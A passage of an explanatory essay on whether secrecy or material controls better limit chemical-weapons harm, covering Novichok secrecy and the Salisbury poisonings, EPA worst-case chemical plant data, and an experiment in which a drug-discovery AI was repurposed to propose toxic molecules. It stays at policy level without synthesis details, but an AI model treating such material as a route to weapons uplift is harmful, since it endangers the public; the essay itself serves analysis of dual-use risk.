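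The silence continued after Mirzayanov published technical details about the agents in a memoir at the end of 2008. In April 2009, American diplomats were preparing for a meeting of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods. The US State Department's *Australia Group* (2009), a confidential cable that later leaked, told them to avoid substantive discussion of the book. If others raised it, they were to express "a lack of familiarity with the issue" and report the conversation.

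The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichok agents in 2011 but could not confirm what outsiders had written about them. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that published accounts contradicted one another. In 2016 Iranian scientists published measurements that could help laboratories recognise some of the agents. BESA Center's *The Peculiar Chronology of Persistent Nerve Agents* quotes their stated aim of improving the OPCW's reference database for inspections. Their work was useful to defenders but also showed that skilled chemists outside the old Soviet programme could study these agents in a laboratory.

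### Salisbury and the change to the lists

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok agent, and the prime minister announced this on 12 March. The Skripals and a police officer who had also been exposed survived. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and she died eight days later.

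Russia denied involvement and said it had never developed such agents, although Proekt points out that it had once put Mirzayanov on trial for disclosing them. A public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have approved the operation, according to a parliamentary statement in Westminster Brief's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry*.

After the attack, governments finally discussed the agents openly at the OPCW. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of them to Schedule 1. Russia made a rival proposal the next month, and each side resisted the other's proposal. Members approved both in November 2019, after Russia dropped the most disputed part of its own. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first change to the lists.

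About ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent similar to the new entries but not among them, according to Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020). The general-purpose criterion still made the attack illegal, but members had no duty to declare that agent. A list can always miss a variant, and a determined state can learn from each addition which substances inspectors will now look for.

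### Whether silence delayed attackers or defenders

Western silence about Novichok agents did not delay Russia, which already had them. It may have delayed other states or terrorists, but there is little evidence either way. Nobody without a link to Russia is known to have used a Novichok agent in the decade after the memoir appeared. That may be because the secrecy worked, or because others were content with older agents that were easier to read about.

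The earliest suspected murder with a Novichok agent involved a leak of the substance itself. In 1995 somebody poisoned the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi and his secretary. IDSA (2018) describes an investigation that linked their deaths to Novichok. A chemist from the state weapons institute reportedly admitted to selling the poison. If so, the killer didn't need to know how to make it, and better guards and records at the institute would have done more to prevent the murder than keeping the chemistry secret.

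Silence about the agents affected some defenders much more than others. British military scientists knew enough to identify the agent within days, despite their government's secrecy. The OPCW was less well prepared. Kelle found that when the OPCW asked its advisers about the agents in 2018, no public document contained verifiable information on their toxicity, treatment for victims or protective equipment. Data for detecting the agents were also lacking, with the 2016 study a notable exception. Laboratories working for the OPCW still confirmed Britain's identification within weeks, but they had a British result to compare with their own.

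General defences reduced the harm from this ignorance. Hughes (2025) explains in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* that doctors can test for the effect nerve agents share without knowing which one a patient was exposed to. Intensive care saved the Skripals, although no antidote is certain to work. Hughes found that Sturgess received appropriate care and that her condition was unsurvivable, so more openness about the agents' chemistry would probably not have saved her once she was exposed.

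Ambulance crews needed simpler information. Bevan Brittan's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry final report published* notes that early nerve-agent poisoning can look like an opiate overdose, and that trainers have since added guidance on the difference. This had not affected the treatment in Amesbury. But Sturgess's family, quoted by The Independent, said important training should have reached more emergency staff after the first attack. They also contrasted the advice the public received before her death with the clear warning afterwards not to pick up items. Hughes thought the earlier advice was reasonable. Neither the training nor the warning would have taught anyone to make the poison, so secrecy about the agents was no reason to withhold either.

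Secrecy about the agents also made them harder to control. Between 1997 and 2020, no member had to declare work with them under Schedule 1. Listing them earlier would have given inspectors a reason to prepare detection methods and other governments a clearer basis for asking questions, although Russia, which has denied the whole programme, might still have lied. Reference data on the newly listed agents entered the OPCW's official database only in 2021 and 2022.

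The case for silence was reasonable in 1993, when few people knew the details. It became much weaker after the memoir came out, although refusing to comment still kept readers unsure which published details were correct. In the years before Salisbury, governments could have shared detection data and medical advice with the OPCW in confidence. Instead, the United States, in its cable, discouraged discussion even within a group of friendly governments set up to stop the spread of chemical weapons.

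Exclusive knowledge made an attacker easier to identify, and publication reduced that benefit. In April 2018 a Russian defence ministry expert told the OPCW that, given the open literature, any modern laboratory with suitable equipment, protection and staff could have produced such agents. The argument was self-serving, and British investigators had much other evidence, including the suspects' movements. But a government that publishes threat knowledge makes such denials somewhat more plausible.

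### Worst-case data for chemical plants

An attacker can also use chemicals that a company already keeps in large tanks. American law requires thousands of plants to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). These plans include an analysis of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. When the EPA prepared to put these analyses online in the late 1990s, the FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets.

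Congress blocked the plan in August 1999 and ordered studies of the risks and benefits. One was a Department of Justice assessment from April 2000. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors environmental data, cites it in comments on the latest proposed changes. In August 2000 the government set up reading rooms. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* reports that visitors to the 55 rooms now open may read the analyses for up to ten sites a month but may not photocopy or remove them. The law also lets state and local officials see the data for their work, and local emergency planning committees may show it to the public.

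This arrangement is a rare attempt to keep knowledge scattered without making it secret. With roughly 12,000 plants in the programme, one person reading ten analyses a month would need about a century to see them all. Residents can still learn about the nearest plant, but so can attackers, and an attacker who has already chosen a target can learn a good deal from a map and a look through the fence. The limits mainly stop people from ranking plants across the country. Such a ranking would be most useful to an attacker with no particular target in mind, but it would also help journalists and researchers looking for the most dangerous sites.

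Accidents are a much more frequent danger than terrorism at these plants. The Environmental Protection Network (2026), a group of former EPA staff, cites 81 reportable accidents in 2023 and an EPA finding that about 27 per cent of such accidents have effects beyond the site, which would be about 22 of the 81. People who live nearby need to know whether to leave or stay indoors in an accident, but may have to travel a long way to a reading room to find out what could happen.

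Firefighters need more detail, and sooner. In 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The ammonium nitrate that exploded was not covered by the EPA's programme, so opening its files would not have warned them. But the disaster prompted the government to reconsider what companies must tell the people who respond to accidents, and the rules have changed with each administration since:

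| Year | Change to the rules on information |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The EPA requires more public disclosure, but most of the key provisions never take effect |
| 2019 | The EPA cuts back public disclosure, citing security, and keeps access for first responders |
| 2024 | People who live near a plant gain the right to request information about it |
| 2026 | The EPA proposes further changes, which it says would balance public access with site security |

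EPA (2026) published the latest proposal on 24 February and does not appear to have finalised it. The reading rooms therefore remain in use, and EPA stated on its website in August that the public could still "access or request certain" information about plants. Both the 2019 and 2024 rules provide for first responders to have safety information, so the dispute is mainly about residents' access. Giving neighbours the facts about one plant adds little to what a local attacker could find out, so the case for the 2024 approach is fairly strong, and stronger than the case for an unrestricted national database of worst-case analyses.

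Reducing the hazard would help against both accidents and attacks. After the attacks of September 2001, the main sewage works in Washington, DC, quickly replaced its chlorine gas with a safer alternative, which made the old worst-case analysis useless to an attacker. According to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), the 2026 proposal would no longer require existing plants to analyse whether they could switch to safer technologies. Residents who know about a danger can press for safer technologies, as in Shapiro and Siegel's argument about publicity. In 2023, Congress also let lapse a separate programme that had required security measures at high-risk chemical sites. It is hard to justify restricting information for security while relaxing the physical protection that the restriction is meant to support.

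### A drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

AI could be used to design chemical weapons that are on no list because nobody has thought of them. In 2021 the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak at a conference about how new technologies might be misused. The company used AI to propose new medicines, and its software normally avoided toxic molecules. For the conference, its scientists made the software look for them instead.

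*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold for predicted toxicity in less than six hours. They included VX, other known agents and new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. The team did not publish the new molecules, but acknowledged that deleting the results would not erase the knowledge of how to produce them again.

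Like the altered proteins in the DNA screening study, the molecules were only predictions. The team made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted, stable enough to use, or possible to make. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, also objected that the world already had plenty of chemical warfare agents without help from AI. This is a good reason to doubt that the experiment greatly increased the danger from terrorists, who would find a well-documented agent much easier to make than an untested one. New agents are more attractive to a state that wants to avoid detection or blame, as the Soviet programme suggests.

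The team first told specialists at the conference, then published in a journal. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team also briefed the White House science office. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that no vendor could write a patch. Other drug companies, academic chemists and software developers needed the warning, and there were too many of them to tell in private. Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before", and the team had given little thought to misuse until the invitation.

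Publishing the idea while withholding the molecules was therefore a sensible compromise. It created an idea hazard, since anyone with similar software could try the same thing, but the idea was simple enough that others would probably have had it soon. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for the industry. The OPCW held a workshop on AI-assisted chemistry in June 2022 (OPCW, 2023), but neither the paper nor the workshop led to binding rules on such software.

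Concern has since shifted to chatbots that help people make known weapons, which Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 could do. Such help is more worrying than a list of untested molecules because it could remove some of the practical obstacles that have limited the harm from public knowledge. If it does, preventing harm will depend more on controlling materials.

### How the two kinds of control compare

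Material controls helped eliminate declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, which secrecy about chemistry could never have done. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 metric tons they had declared, Arms Control Today reports, even though the knowledge of how to make most of those weapons was public throughout. Inspectors could count and check the weapons as members destroyed them, but nobody can confirm that a government no longer knows how to make one. The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit, because many armies had come to see chemical weapons as more trouble than they were worth.

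Inspection works best on what governments declare. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and less than six months later Russian agents used an undeclared weapon in Salisbury. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine. Chlorine is hard to control because people need it to treat water.

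The Islamic State's attacks are better evidence that materials matter. The group used chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria while it controlled cities with laboratories, industrial chemicals and trained staff. Its chemical attacks largely stopped as it lost that territory, although its members presumably remembered what they had learned.

Secrecy has a weaker record, partly because its successes can't be seen. It may have kept the Novichok agents from some attackers, but it did not stop the state that had them, and it left the treaty's inspectors poorly prepared. The limits on chemical-plant data have done less obvious harm in about 26 years, because local officials and most residents who make the effort can still see the data on a particular site.

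The two kinds of control can also support each other. After the Salisbury attack, the Australia Group added ingredients of Novichok agents to its export control list, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, although coverage remains uneven. Suppliers can refuse suspicious orders only if somebody has told them what to look for. Export controls make it harder to build an arsenal, or for a small group to get started, but they offer little protection against a government that wants to kill one person and can make the small amount it needs in its own laboratory.
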